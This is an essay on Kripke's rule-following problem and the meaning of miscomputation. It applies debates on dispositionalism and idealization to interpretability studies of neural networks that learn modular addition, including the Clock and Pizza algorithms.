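*Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler 1987) takes Kripke's complaint to be that computational accounts have no non-circular way to say that a physical system realizes a function with an infinite domain. Stabler argues that a very minor and natural elaboration of the standard account removes the problem. On the standard account, roughly, a system computes a function if we can match its physical states with inputs and outputs so that the system goes from each input to the function's value. One natural elaboration requires this only under certain conditions, such as steady power, freely moving gears and enough memory. Stating these conditions in physical terms avoids the circularity.

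But the conditions don't pick out one function. "While the gear moves freely, this machine multiplies" and "while the gear sticks, this machine nultiplies" (taking N as 100 again) are both non-circular, and both can be true. Such descriptions may be all Stabler needs to defend the claim that physical systems compute particular functions, since a system can compute different functions under different conditions. But they aren't enough to justify calling the sticking a fault. They also help little with the modulo-113 network, because its domain is finite and the difficulty Stabler addresses does not arise there.

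*Computational Implementation* (2016) rejects the demand for a non-circular account of physical realization. It treats realization as a primitive concept, arguing that most philosophically interesting concepts resist reduction to others. This fairly answers anyone who thinks computers are suspect until someone defines "realize". But it doesn't settle which program the machine with the sticky gear realizes, and two people who disagree about that would have nothing further to appeal to.

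### Accounts of miscomputation

Other philosophers try to supply the missing program y. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings according to a general rule. "Function" here means purpose, and Coelho Mollo notes in *Against computational perspectivalism* that Piccinini's view relies crucially on natural teleology, the idea that nature itself contains purposes. If a system has a purpose in this sense, "malfunctioning" has a definite meaning for it, and whether the sticky gear is a fault depends on what the machine is for.

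We then have to find a purpose for something that fell from the sky. In biology, purpose is usually attributed to natural selection. Burgess thinks Darwinians can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that this is what the heart is for. Buechner objects, according to Feser, that for any program we suppose natural selection gave us, there is another with equal survival value. We have more to go on with the modulo-113 network than with the brain, because its training is on record and its trainers wrote down the labels they wanted. To see how much those facts can justify, we need to look at networks that were deliberately given wrong labels.

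Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways computing can go wrong at each level between a system's design and its physical implementation, and conclude that the ordinary notion of malfunction covers only one type. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, objects that Piccinini and Fresco and Primiero conflate miscomputing with the malfunction of a computing mechanism. Piccinini writes that if the mechanism malfunctions, a miscomputation occurs. But a calculator whose battery dies halfway through a sum has malfunctioned without giving any answer. Tucker says that a system that miscomputes is still computing, so an account of miscomputation has to specify what a system computes while it is faulty.

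Interpretability researchers need Tucker's distinction between what a system computes and what it should compute, because their networks always produce an output. The modulo-5 network computes something definite when it answers 0 to 3 + 4. The distinction is clear, but it leaves Kripke's conclusion in place, and an account of what the system should compute still has to come from elsewhere.

Dewhurst denies that miscomputation exists and recognizes only hardware problems and programming errors. The network's answer of 0 to 3 + 4 is hard for him to classify, because the chip did what the weights required and no programmer wrote the weights. One might call it a programming error by the people who chose the training data and stopped training too soon, but the training program could have run exactly as they wrote it. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that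 an artefact dysfunctions when it sometimes does not, or never can, do what it is supposed to do. The network dysfunctions at 3 + 4 by that definition, but the definition presupposes a standard for what the network is supposed to do. None of these accounts derives a standard from the machine, and they differ over how to classify the error once somebody has supplied one.

### Buechner's extension to all computers

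Kripke was concerned with minds. In a 2018 article, Buechner applies the argument to ordinary physical computers and claims that it threatens the textbook definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. Buechner thinks that if nothing settles which computation a machine performs, we may never know exactly what computers are.

Buechner presents the difficulty as a branching tree. Each step of a machine's operation can be read as computing F normally, or as computing some other function G while broken down. Even with only these two options, the number of possible readings doubles at every step, so ten steps allow 1,024. Buechner also distinguishes weak skepticism about a claim, which allows that some source of evidence could justify it, from strong skepticism, which rules out every such source. He argues that his problem goes beyond weak skepticism.

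For a network, this seems right about claims that an event was a breakdown but wrong about claims that compare the network with a stated formula. The branches of the tree agree on every weight, activation and answer and differ only over which events were breakdowns, so even complete knowledge of the network would not rule out any branch. But researchers have tested the claim that "considered as an implementation of the five-cosine formula, this network departs from it by 5 percent of the variance". A computer scientist could accept Buechner's argument and define a computer as a machine that performs computations relative to a program. The definition would be less simple, but engineers would carry on as before, since they always have a program in mind.

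Someone who buys a calculator to add things up can stipulate that it is an adder. Buechner notes that this raises the questions of which user gets to stipulate and what competence that user needs, but he leaves both aside. Stipulating is easier for a trained network than he suggests, at least at this scale, because the researchers can list the right answer for all 12,769 inputs. That leaves no unlisted case on which two readings of the list could differ. But making the list does not turn it into a fact about the weights.

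### Simplicity

Perhaps the machine computes the simplest function that fits its behavior. Addition is simpler than quaddition, and multiplication is simpler than nultiplication. Kripke objected that no one had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure might itself need interpreting. Burgess thinks later followers of the philosopher David Lewis have a better version, on which some distinctions exist in nature regardless of what humans find simple. Our limited use of a word may then be enough to pick out a natural function, much as a jeweler's tap splits a crystal along one of its own planes. Burgess finds this idea incredible but has no argument against it, and he asks whether Kripke has anything more substantial to say.

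Kripke's first objection is easy to answer for a network, because researchers can count how many numbers a description uses. A description that uses a handful of frequencies and wave heights is far shorter than a table of 12,769 answers, which is a good reason to describe the network as an adder. But its brevity is no reason to treat whatever it omits as a fault in the network. The formula gt for the speed of a falling body is simpler than the true formula for a body falling through air, but air resistance doesn't make the body's fall incorrect.

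### Thin and thick correctness

All these replies use the word "correct", which can mean two things. An answer is correct in a thin sense if it agrees with a function that someone has named, and in a thick sense if it is the answer that the speaker or machine ought to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* makes a related distinction. As a matter of arithmetic, the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anyone thinks, but whether "125" is the right reply to "68 + 57" depends on which function the speaker means by "+".

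Philosophers disagree about whether the thick sense comes automatically with meaning. Paul Boghossian wrote in 1989 that if the word "green" means green, it follows immediately that the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. Almost everyone accepts this, but many readers of Kripke take him to have claimed more, that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Daniel Whiting as a defender of this stronger claim. He holds that meaning something by a word permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can override both. The encyclopedia lists Anandi Hattiangadi and, by 2005, Boghossian among the critics.

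A child who calls a red traffic light "green" as a joke illustrates the critics' position. She has applied the word incorrectly. If she wants people to believe her, she should not have said it, but that "should" comes from what she wants, and it is hard to see how the word's meaning gives her any further duty. If the critics are right, correctness in the thin sense is just a classification, like being taller than a meter, and every "ought" has to come from somebody's aims.

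Measuring a network's accuracy requires only thin correctness, but thin correctness is equally available for every function. The modulo-113 network agrees with subtraction modulo 113 on only 113 of its 12,769 questions, the ones where the second number is 0. Measured against subtraction, it gives 12,656 wrong answers. That is true, but it would be absurd to say that the network subtracts very noisily. So an answer isn't noise just because it disagrees with some function, even a simple and familiar one.

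Addition differs from subtraction here partly in fit, since the network agrees with addition everywhere. But fit alone cannot justify calling the last 5 percent noise, because a complete list of the network's own logits would fit perfectly and leave nothing over. The researcher also has to stop at the cosines and say that the network was meant to, or ought to, go no further. Calling the rest a "remainder" requires only the thin standard, a stated function to subtract, but "noise", if it means anything more, implies that the activity interferes with something that should have happened, which requires the thick standard.

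*Computational Intention*, an article on how programs relate to their specifications, describes the extra ingredient as the act of taking something *as* a specification. It distinguishes this act from the specification's content, and says the act makes the specification govern the program. If a program and a table of sums disagree, the table's content shows where. The program has to change, rather than the table, only if someone has taken the table as the specification. Otherwise the table is just another description, and a mismatch counts against it, as it would against a wrong circuit description.

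## The speaker with unlimited memory and the ideal gas

The machine that fell from the sky has no specification, but a speaker may not need one if her own dispositions can set the standard of correctness. Dispositionalism holds that a speaker's dispositions to use a sign fix what she means by it. On this view, if she would answer 125 to 68 + 57, and would give the sum for every other pair of numbers, then she means addition by "+".

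Dispositions cover more cases than past behavior does. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and someone who has never seen 68 + 57 may still be disposed to answer 125. Her past answers fit quus as well as addition, but a disposition to answer 125 would fit only addition.

A speaker's dispositions are also limited. Someone who reads one digit per second for a hundred years gets through about 3.2 billion digits. She has no disposition to add two numbers longer than that, because she would die before she finished reading them. If her dispositions alone determine what she means, she means a function that agrees with addition on short numbers and has no value on long ones. Rest, sobriety and a quiet room would not extend her lifespan or memory enough to change this. Podlaskowski and Jones therefore distinguish such optimal conditions from idealized ones, which give the speaker traits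 she lacks, such as unlimited memory. Dispositionalists who want "+" to mean addition need idealized conditions.

Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, quotes the more sarcastic of Kripke's two objections to imagining a speaker with unlimited memory. Kripke asks how anyone could know what he would say if his brain were stuffed with extra matter and some magic elixir prolonged his life, and he suggests leaving such speculation to science fiction writers.

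Kripke also objects that the procedure is circular. There could be two enlarged versions of the speaker, one that goes on adding forever and one that adds numbers of up to four billion digits and answers 5 to anything longer. Both match the real speaker on every question she could take in. The dispositionalist wants to consult the version that goes on adding, and the natural reason for preferring it is that the real speaker means addition. But her dispositions were supposed to establish that she means addition. Kripke concludes that the idealized responses are determinate only if the function she meant is already settled.

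### Fodor's law and the ideal gas law

Jerry Fodor answered the complaint that such idealizations are science fiction in 1990. He proposed the law that if we had unbounded memory then, other things being equal, we could work out m + n for any m and n. He did not claim to know what else would happen to a person with unbounded memory, and he did not think he had to. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws, which treat molecules as perfectly elastic, even though this would require a world without electrical forces and nobody knows what such a world would be like.

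Martin Kusch replied in 2005 that the comparison with physics works against Fodor. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Kusch listed three features of this law that he thought all respectable idealized laws share.

| Kusch's test | Ideal gas law | Fodor's law |
|---|---|---|
| Does it belong to a body of theory? | Yes, the kinetic theory of gases | No, and it isn't clear which science it would belong to |
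| Does it approximate real behavior? | Yes, measured pressures come close | No, it covers numbers far too large for anyone to try |
| Can we improve its predictions by removing idealizations? | Yes, by allowing for attraction between molecules | Nobody knows how |

For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-liter container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 24.9 bar, and the measured value is about 22. Van der Waals's equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 22.4 bar. The ideal law meets the standard for an idealization here because its prediction is roughly right and a more realistic description brings it closer to the measurement.

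Kowalenko rejects all three tests as general requirements. Requiring a law to belong to a body of theory would rule out groundbreaking laws, since scientists rarely discover whole systems of laws at once. This objection seems right, although it only shows that Fodor's law might belong to a theory one day.

Kowalenko argues against the demand for gradual improvement with an example from the philosopher Ronald Laymon. A hundred forces act on a particle along one line. Ninety-nine of them have the same strength F and alternate in direction, and the last has strength 2F and points against the first. A scientist who discovers the forces one at a time calculates a total of F, then 0, then F, and so on. After ninety-nine forces her total is F, the same as after one, and only the hundredth force brings her to the true total of −F. So making a model more realistic need not bring it steadily closer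 to the truth. But her model does reach the true total in the end, because there is a complete list of forces. Fodor's law has no such list, which may be Kusch's real worry.

### Isolating a component

Kowalenko's main argument is against the demand for approximation. Some idealizations, he says, are attempts to separate nature into its real components, and these can fit the data worse than a rival and still be better laws. His example, which he takes from the philosopher Chuang Liu, assumes that Newton's law of gravitation is exactly true. Compare two false equations for the force between two bodies of masses m and M at a distance r:

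F = GmM/r² + a

F = GmM/r² + b sin(ωr)

If b is smaller than a, the equation with the sine is the better approximation at almost any distance. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the constant adds an error of 0.2 to every predicted force, and the sine adds at most 0.1. Yet Kowalenko says the equation with the constant is closer to the form of Newton's law, and so better represents the structure of reality.

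This judgment depends on already knowing Newton's law. Somebody who had only the measurements and the two equations couldn't say which was closer to the true form, and the interpreter of a network is in that position. But the equations also differ in how well they predict the change in force between two distances. The constant in the first equation cancels out, so its prediction is exactly right, while the equation with the sine can be wrong by as much as 0.2. "Closer in form" can therefore be tested without knowing Newton's law, provided one decides to compare changes in force rather than forces.

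The same choice arises for networks, because the closer of two descriptions can depend on whether one compares logits or probabilities. For the modulo-113 network, a description that adds 0.2 to all 113 logits still gives every probability exactly. A description that adds 0.1 to just one logit has smaller logit errors but gets the probabilities wrong.

Kowalenko also tries to show that the disposition to add is a real component of human beings. He combines two studies of mental arithmetic in which adults made errors on about 1 percent of single-digit additions, 18 percent of small problems of the form x + y − z and 28 percent of the two-digit versions. In other research, children did arithmetic more slowly than older subjects but no less accurately, which he attributes to less efficient working memory, the short-term store for intermediate results. He concludes that working memory and the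 understanding of addition are separate systems, and that memory limits the understanding somewhat as a speed limiter holds back a powerful engine. It is simpler to suppose that people are trying to add very large numbers and failing than that they are succeeding at some more complicated function.

This is a reasonable inference about psychology, though a weak one for such large numbers. Three points from different kinds of problem don't tell us much about a curve that is supposed to continue without limit. Kowalenko concedes that no study has directly tested whether people who are asked to add are adding, because psychologists take their word for it. The error rates also measure disagreement with the true sum, so the same answers would give different error rates if someone proposed that the subjects were computing a function with gaps in it. Addition is favored because it gives a short account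 of the answers and because memory independently explains why they get worse, and the "errors" as such add no further support.

### Exceptions that happen every time

Fodor's law contains the phrase "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. According to Kowalenko's summary, Kusch separately argued that this phrase can excuse a law's failures when they result from a badly set up experiment or random interference, but that systematic, reproducible failures require scientists to revise the law.

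By this rule nobody could excuse any failure of a trained network's circuit description. If the five-cosine formula gets the logits for 20 + 30 slightly wrong, it gets them wrong in the same way every time, because the weights don't change. Calling this error "noise" is therefore misleading. An engineer can average ten readings of a noisy voltage, but ten runs of the modulo-113 network on 20 + 30 give the same logits.

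Kusch's rule is too strict, as he acknowledged. Kowalenko points out that most laws in psychology have systematic exceptions. People who want something usually do what they believe will get it, but many other desires and beliefs can stop them, and will stop them again in the same circumstances. Kusch therefore allowed that a law may describe one disposition acting alone, even if that disposition never does act alone. But he did not believe that a person's disposition to add would survive in a brain the size of a universe.

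A circuit description can use the same allowance, since Nanda and colleagues' cosines may be one component of a network in which other components are always present. Kusch's doubt about enlarged brains does not apply here, because a researcher can build the idealized version and run it, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced the network's logits with a fitted sum of five cosines. But researchers could run many idealized versions, and they still need a reason to treat this one as showing what the network does.

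### Many idealizations, one abstraction

Podlaskowski and Jones think Kripke's deepest objection is that there are many ways to idealize the same trait, which they call the Problem of Multiplicity. One can treat the Earth as a perfect sphere, as a point or as flat. One can give a speaker unlimited memory in a carbon-based brain or in a silicon one, and nothing guarantees that the two would give the same answers. The silicon version might quadd rather than add. Even if psychologists had already agreed to idealize memory, they would still have to choose how, and Podlaskowski and Jones see no way to choose except by asking which version means what the real speaker means.

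They recommend abstraction instead, because a trait can be left out of a model in only one way. A model of a speaker can leave out memory, and what she means by "+" is then whatever the model is disposed to do in good conditions. To explain how a model with no stated memory can be disposed to add, they use a version of the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what she manages to do with it. However, Kripke had objected that nobody can tell which dispositions belong to the competence without first knowing which function she meant. They compare the model to a computer that has the hardware to run a game but no monitor to show it on.

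The proposal works only if psychologists can list the traits that don't matter to understanding "+" without mentioning what "+" means. Podlaskowski and Jones are confident that they can. They point to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who works out which traits matter to meaning from evolutionary history and from what meaning is in general, without looking at particular words. They also say that abstraction deals only with the finite reach of our dispositions, and that the difference between correct and incorrect use needs some other treatment.

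Abstraction works well for writing circuit descriptions, since a description can give the cosine formula and leave out the 79 neurons that fit it badly. But anyone who runs the network without those neurons has to replace their outputs with some number, as in any ablation, and there are many to choose from. The missing monitor is a poor comparison here, because a computer works without one, whereas the network's final weights have to multiply something.

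### Why these dispositions?

Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, argues that dispositionalists would still face a problem even if they found a class of dispositions that matched addition perfectly. ("Kripkenstein" is the philosophers' name for Kripke's version of Wittgenstein.) Everybody also has dispositions to give other answers, for instance when drunk or exhausted, and these are just as real. The dispositionalist has to explain why the sober dispositions, rather than the drunken ones, fix the meaning of "+". Guardo calls this the privilege argument and credits the idea to remarks by Paul Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi.

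The dispositionalist cannot justify favoring the sober dispositions by saying that the sober answers are right. The answer 125 to "68 + 57" is right only if "+" means addition, and on the dispositionalist's theory "+" means addition only if the sober dispositions are the ones that count.

Another reply appeals to ideal conditions. Guardo argues that if these include an enlarged brain, the dispositions match addition, but the speaker doesn't now have them. If the conditions include only a long life and a supply of pencils and paper, she already has the dispositions, but some people have incurable habits of making mistakes and would still get sums wrong. Guardo grants that a better set of conditions might avoid both difficulties, but the only reason he can find to prefer it to the second version is that it yields addition, which makes the reply circular again.

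The point about the enlarged brain comes from an earlier article, *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (2012), where Guardo argues that whether something has a disposition depends on properties it actually has. For example, it would be odd to say that a radio switched off and tuned to one wavelength is disposed to receive a different one in ideal conditions, on the grounds that those conditions include retuning it. By that reasoning, any radio would be simultaneously disposed to receive every station within its range.

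The most developed dispositionalist theory is Jared Warren's, from 2020. Warren counts only answers that a speaker gives in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and tends to repeat when she checks. For huge numbers he relies on what he calls composite dispositions. Someone too slow to finish a fifteen-digit sum before she dies is still disposed to do each step of it, such as adding 9 and 5, then 3, 2 and the carried 1, and these small dispositions together determine the answer. Guardo objects that owning the bricks for a house is not the same as owning a house. If the speaker is also disposed to give some wrong answer to the whole sum, it isn't clear why her dispositions to do the individual steps should outweigh that one.

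Guardo considers two defenses against his demand. The first is that the demand is unfair, because nobody asks other reductive theories to justify themselves in this way. Guardo replies that people do. Neuroscientists who locate the storage of general knowledge in the neocortex are expected to explain what is special about the neocortex, and they offer evidence from patients with brain injuries. The second defense, suggested by a referee, splits the explanation into two stages. Physicists explain heat by molecular motion, and only then explain why you ought not to put your hand in boiling water. Similarly, dispositions could explain what "+" refers to, and its reference could then explain how one ought to answer. Guardo replies that the cases differ, since for "+" to refer to addition just is for certain answers to be correct. Someone who thinks that reference is an ordinary fact, from which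 correctness follows only in the thin sense of agreement with a named function, can accept the two stages and escape most of the argument's force.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sides with Guardo and challenges Warren's conditions. Suppose a speaker answers 125 to 68 + 57 however often we ask. A rival function agrees with addition except on prime-numbered attempts, when it requires the answer 5. Primes become rarer as we count upwards, falling from 25 percent of the first 100 numbers to 16.8 percent of the first 1,000 and about 8 percent of the first million. The share of attempts on which the speaker disagrees with the rival therefore shrinks towards zero. Warren's condition on repeated checking requires only this, so it does not distinguish addition from the rival.

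Comparing the two functions directly would work better than Warren's threshold. After 1,000 attempts, the speaker has disagreed with the rival 168 times but never with addition, which is also simpler to state. A dispositionalist who ranked functions by fit and simplicity could reject Berg's rival without mentioning what the speaker means.

The ranking doesn't help with Berg's more general objection. Warren admits that some mistakes may occur even in his normal conditions, and Berg asks what makes them mistakes. If the speaker's dispositions in those conditions determine what she means, then whatever she does there should be right by definition. Warren needs a standard apart from those dispositions to call any of it an error, and his theory was supposed to do without one.

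### The cosine formula under Kusch's tests

The description of the modulo-113 network does much better than Fodor's law on Kusch's tests, and it is worth seeing why.

The description of the modular addition circuit arguably belongs to the beginnings of a theory, at least for small networks that do arithmetic. It uses trigonometric identities and the Fourier transform, which are old mathematics, although they are not laws about neural networks. Nanda and colleagues also report broadly similar results for networks with other numbers of layers, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

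The formula approximates the network's real behavior, explaining 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Researchers can test it on all 12,769 questions, whereas Fodor's law covers cases that can't be tested.

Making the formula more realistic also works, and more reliably than it does for Laymon's particle. The logits are exactly a sum of 12,769 waves in the two inputs, of which only twenty are large. Because the waves are orthogonal, restoring any missing wave at its true height always raises the share of variance explained. With all of them restored, the description is the network's own table of logits. Any network that adds, subtracts or answers at random could pass this test, because every table of numbers is a sum of waves, but this network is distinctive in having so few large ones.

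Some realistic details are not worth restoring. Undoing the paper's rounding of the two coefficients at frequency 52 recovers about 0.15 of the 2.6 percentage points that the formula fails to explain there, and at frequency 14 it recovers about 0.01 of the 6.8 points. Most of what the formula fails to explain in these readouts comes from terms that the paper doesn't list.

Nanda and colleagues call the lower loss after some ablations an improvement because they are grading the network against the correct sums as well as describing it. By contrast, van der Waals's 22.4 bar is better than the ideal gas law's 24.9 because it is closer to the measured pressure, and nobody would say that the ideal gas improves on the pressure of the real one.

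Guardo's radio suggests also checking whether an ablation uses only what the network has on each question. Passing on just the ten readout directions meets this standard, because the researcher filters the neurons' activity during a single run. To delete waves from the logits, however, researchers first collect the logits for all 12,769 pairs to find the waves. The cleaned answer to 60 + 70 therefore draws on the network's answers to every other question, which are not available in a single run. The result still holds as a description of the whole table, but it is weaker evidence that the network has, on any one question, a clean adder inside it.

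### Zero or the average

The Problem of Multiplicity arises in its simplest form for the skip connection, the path that carries the attention layer's output past the neurons to the final weights. Nanda and colleagues chose to ignore this path. Replacing its activity with the average raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, and replacing it with zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change. "The network without its skip connection" therefore describes at least two networks, and the rise in loss is nearly 40 percent larger with zero than with the average. The average removes only the part of the activity that varies from question to question, while zero also removes the constant part. Using the activity from another question or the average over the training pairs alone would produce yet other networks.

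There is a reason to choose the average among these that doesn't require knowing what the network is supposed to compute, which would be impossible if Podlaskowski and Jones are right about speakers. Of all fixed values, the average has the smallest mean squared distance from the activity it replaces. If a quantity takes the values 4, 5 and 6, replacing it with 5 gives a mean squared error of 0.67, and replacing it with 0 gives 25.67. The path feeds straight into the final weights, which only multiply and add, so the average also keeps each of the 113 logits as close as possible to its original value. Nobody needs to know that 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113 to work this out, or that the network adds at all. Preferring the average for its lower loss would require that knowledge, because the loss depends on the true sums.

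Simplicity favors zero, which needs no information about the network, while the average needs 128 numbers, one for each value that the path carries. A researcher has to judge how much extra fit would justify those 128 numbers. Two careful people could judge this differently, but neither has to appeal to the function the network is meant to compute, so they avoid the circle that Kripke described.

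So Kripke's charge does not apply to choosing a circuit description. A description has to capture what the network does as briefly as possible, and fit and brevity are enough to rank the candidates once the researcher has chosen a measure for each. Dispositionalists also need their idealized speaker to show which of the real speaker's answers are wrong. Choosing the idealized speaker closest to the real one can't show this, because that speaker makes all the same mistakes.

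Interpretability researchers take on the harder task when they treat the idealized version as the real network and the rest as interference. The clearest case is the restricted loss, for which Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network and applied them to earlier versions of it. They chose these frequencies because the final network used them, which is a good reason when studying how the final circuit developed. But it is like deciding what a child means by "+" from what she will mean at twenty. The description that best fits the network just before cleanup would include the memorized list as well as the cosines.

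## Modular adders whose unexplained remainder was later explained

Researchers who treat the cosine formula as the real modulo-113 network, and the remainder as interference, are also predicting that nobody will find a function for the remainder. Nanda and colleagues worked out which waves enter the 512 neurons and which come out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Between 2023 and 2026 other groups studied this step in similar networks, and something that one group had set aside as unimportant turned out to be part of how such networks add.

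### Adding by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Attention normally scales each embedding by an amount that depends on the input numbers, which lets a transformer multiply. In one version the researchers held these amounts constant, so the network could only add the two embeddings before they reached the neurons. It still learned modular addition perfectly. They concluded that it uses a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They named the new algorithm the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock, because the earlier one adds angles.

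Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b as before, the Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points:

(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

(sin x + sin y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or directly opposite if cos((x − y)/2) is negative. Its distance from the center is |cos((x − y)/2)|. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the disc divides into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

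The network still has to turn half the sum into the whole sum. Neurons can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t. An absolute value also ignores whether the midpoint lay on the near or the far side of the center. The final weights then compare the result with each candidate answer's angle z = w_k c, and the score is

|cos((x − y)/2)| cos(x + y − z)

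This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b. The factor is 1 when a and b are equal and close to 0 when they lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, which puts their midpoint close to the center, where all the slices meet.

Which pairs suffer depends on the frequency. The network's three main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44. If their waves have equal height, the right answer gets these scores:

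| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

For 30 + 4, frequency 17 barely distinguishes between answers, but the other two frequencies still favor 34. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the network got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles, they report 91.4 percent in the main text and 99.7 percent in a footnote, and they don't explain the difference.

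They also checked the formula against the network's logits. With only one circle left in the embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

### The doubled circles

The embedding also contained three fainter circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. At the doubled frequency the midpoint already points in the direction of the whole sum, so no further doubling is necessary. The final weights read it with a minus sign, which gives the score

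−cos(x − y) cos(x + y − z)

When the two numbers are opposite each other on the main circle, x − y is half a turn and −cos(x − y) is 1, so the doubled circle supports the right answer at full strength where the main circle gives no support. When a = b, the doubled circle counts against the right answer, but the main circle's support is strongest there.

Zhong and colleagues saw that this would compensate for the Pizza's weakness, but judged that the doubled circles play no significant role in the trained network's predictions. The network's accuracy was 16.7 percent with these circles alone and 99.7 percent (about ten mistakes in 3,481 sums) without them. They conjectured that the doubled circles form early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them to a remnant.

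Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found evidence against this in a network of nearly the same design. When they compared all its logits with both formulas, the Pizza formula explained 86 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 98 percent, even though the network's constant attention prevents it from multiplying the way a Clock does. The 86 percent is weaker support for the Pizza formula than it seems, because the two formulas are so similar that an exact Clock would score about 81 percent on it.

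Yip and colleagues traced the puzzle to the neurons' weaker inputs. Each neuron receives mainly one wave, and the next largest is almost always at twice the frequency. The neurons use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and equals t/2 + |t|/2 for an input t. The absolute-value half of the network matched the Pizza formula, which explained 99 percent of the variance. The t/2 half passes the double-frequency wave through and adds a term of the same form as the score of Zhong and colleagues' doubled circles.

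The Pizza's factor |cos((x − y)/2)| is a constant 0.64, plus 0.42 cos(x − y), plus smaller waves. If the doubled wave subtracts 0.42 cos(x − y), the factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of running from 0 to 1. The result would therefore look like a Clock, and the Clock formula would explain 99 percent of the variance, close to the 98 percent that Yip and colleagues measured.

The same sort of component looked negligible to a group that measured accuracy and important to a group that examined logits. Zhong and colleagues' 99 percent fit could not reveal the difference, because isolating one circle also deletes its doubled companion. Their network may also have actually relied less on the doubled circles, since they trained it with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01.

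### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues also explained how the neurons double the angle. They sorted the 512 neurons by main frequency and compared the phase of each neuron's input wave, meaning how far the wave is shifted, with the phase of its output wave. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. Leaving aside the factor |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency, a neuron with input phase φ adds this to the score of candidate c:

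w ReLU[cos((x + y)/2 + φ)] cos(z + 2φ)

Here w is a positive number that depends on the neuron. Suppose that each neuron stands for a rectangle placed at φ, with w as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve, which is

∫ ReLU[cos((x + y)/2 + φ)] cos(z + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(x + y − z)

with φ running from −π to π. To see why, write θ for (x + y)/2 + φ. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ + z − x − y), which is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2. Expanding the second cosine gives a part that cancels by symmetry and a part equal to cos(x + y − z) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, which is 2/3. For a negative cos((x − y)/2) the area is the same.

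The approximation is good. The researchers measured its error over all inputs, as a fraction of the integral's average size, and also proved an upper bound:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at any point a rectangle misses the curve by at most twice the distance from that point to the neuron's phase. Yip and colleagues add up these worst cases and allow for output phases that are not exactly double. The total bounds the error for every question, and computing it takes one pass over the neurons instead of 3,481. Any bound below 1 improves on the trivial guess that the integral is zero.

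The bounds are still more than ten times the measured errors. Errors partly cancel between neighboring regions where the rectangles are dense and sparse, and the researchers had no way to calculate by how much without heavy computation. They say that they don't completely understand the integration. The bounds also cover only the absolute-value half of the neurons' output, omitting the t/2 half, which produces the Clock-like logits, as well as the path around the neurons and some smaller inputs.

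The account fits most networks of this kind but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and another 27 came close. Across the 100, the measured errors were below 0.1 for 295 of 358 frequencies.

### Two later accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. Numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 include 3, 10 and 17, and numbers with remainder 10 modulo 13 include 10, 23 and 36. Below 91, only 10 meets both conditions.

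A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but waves can narrow down the answer similarly. In the modulo-113 example, frequency 14 gave nearly equal scores to 9, 17 and 25. Each frequency gives nearly equal scores to a different group of answers, and only the right answer scores near the top at every frequency. The paper estimates that the number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus. With one choice of constants, the estimate for 113 is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five. This agreement is weak evidence because, according to McCracken and colleagues, it isn't clear which constants suit real networks.

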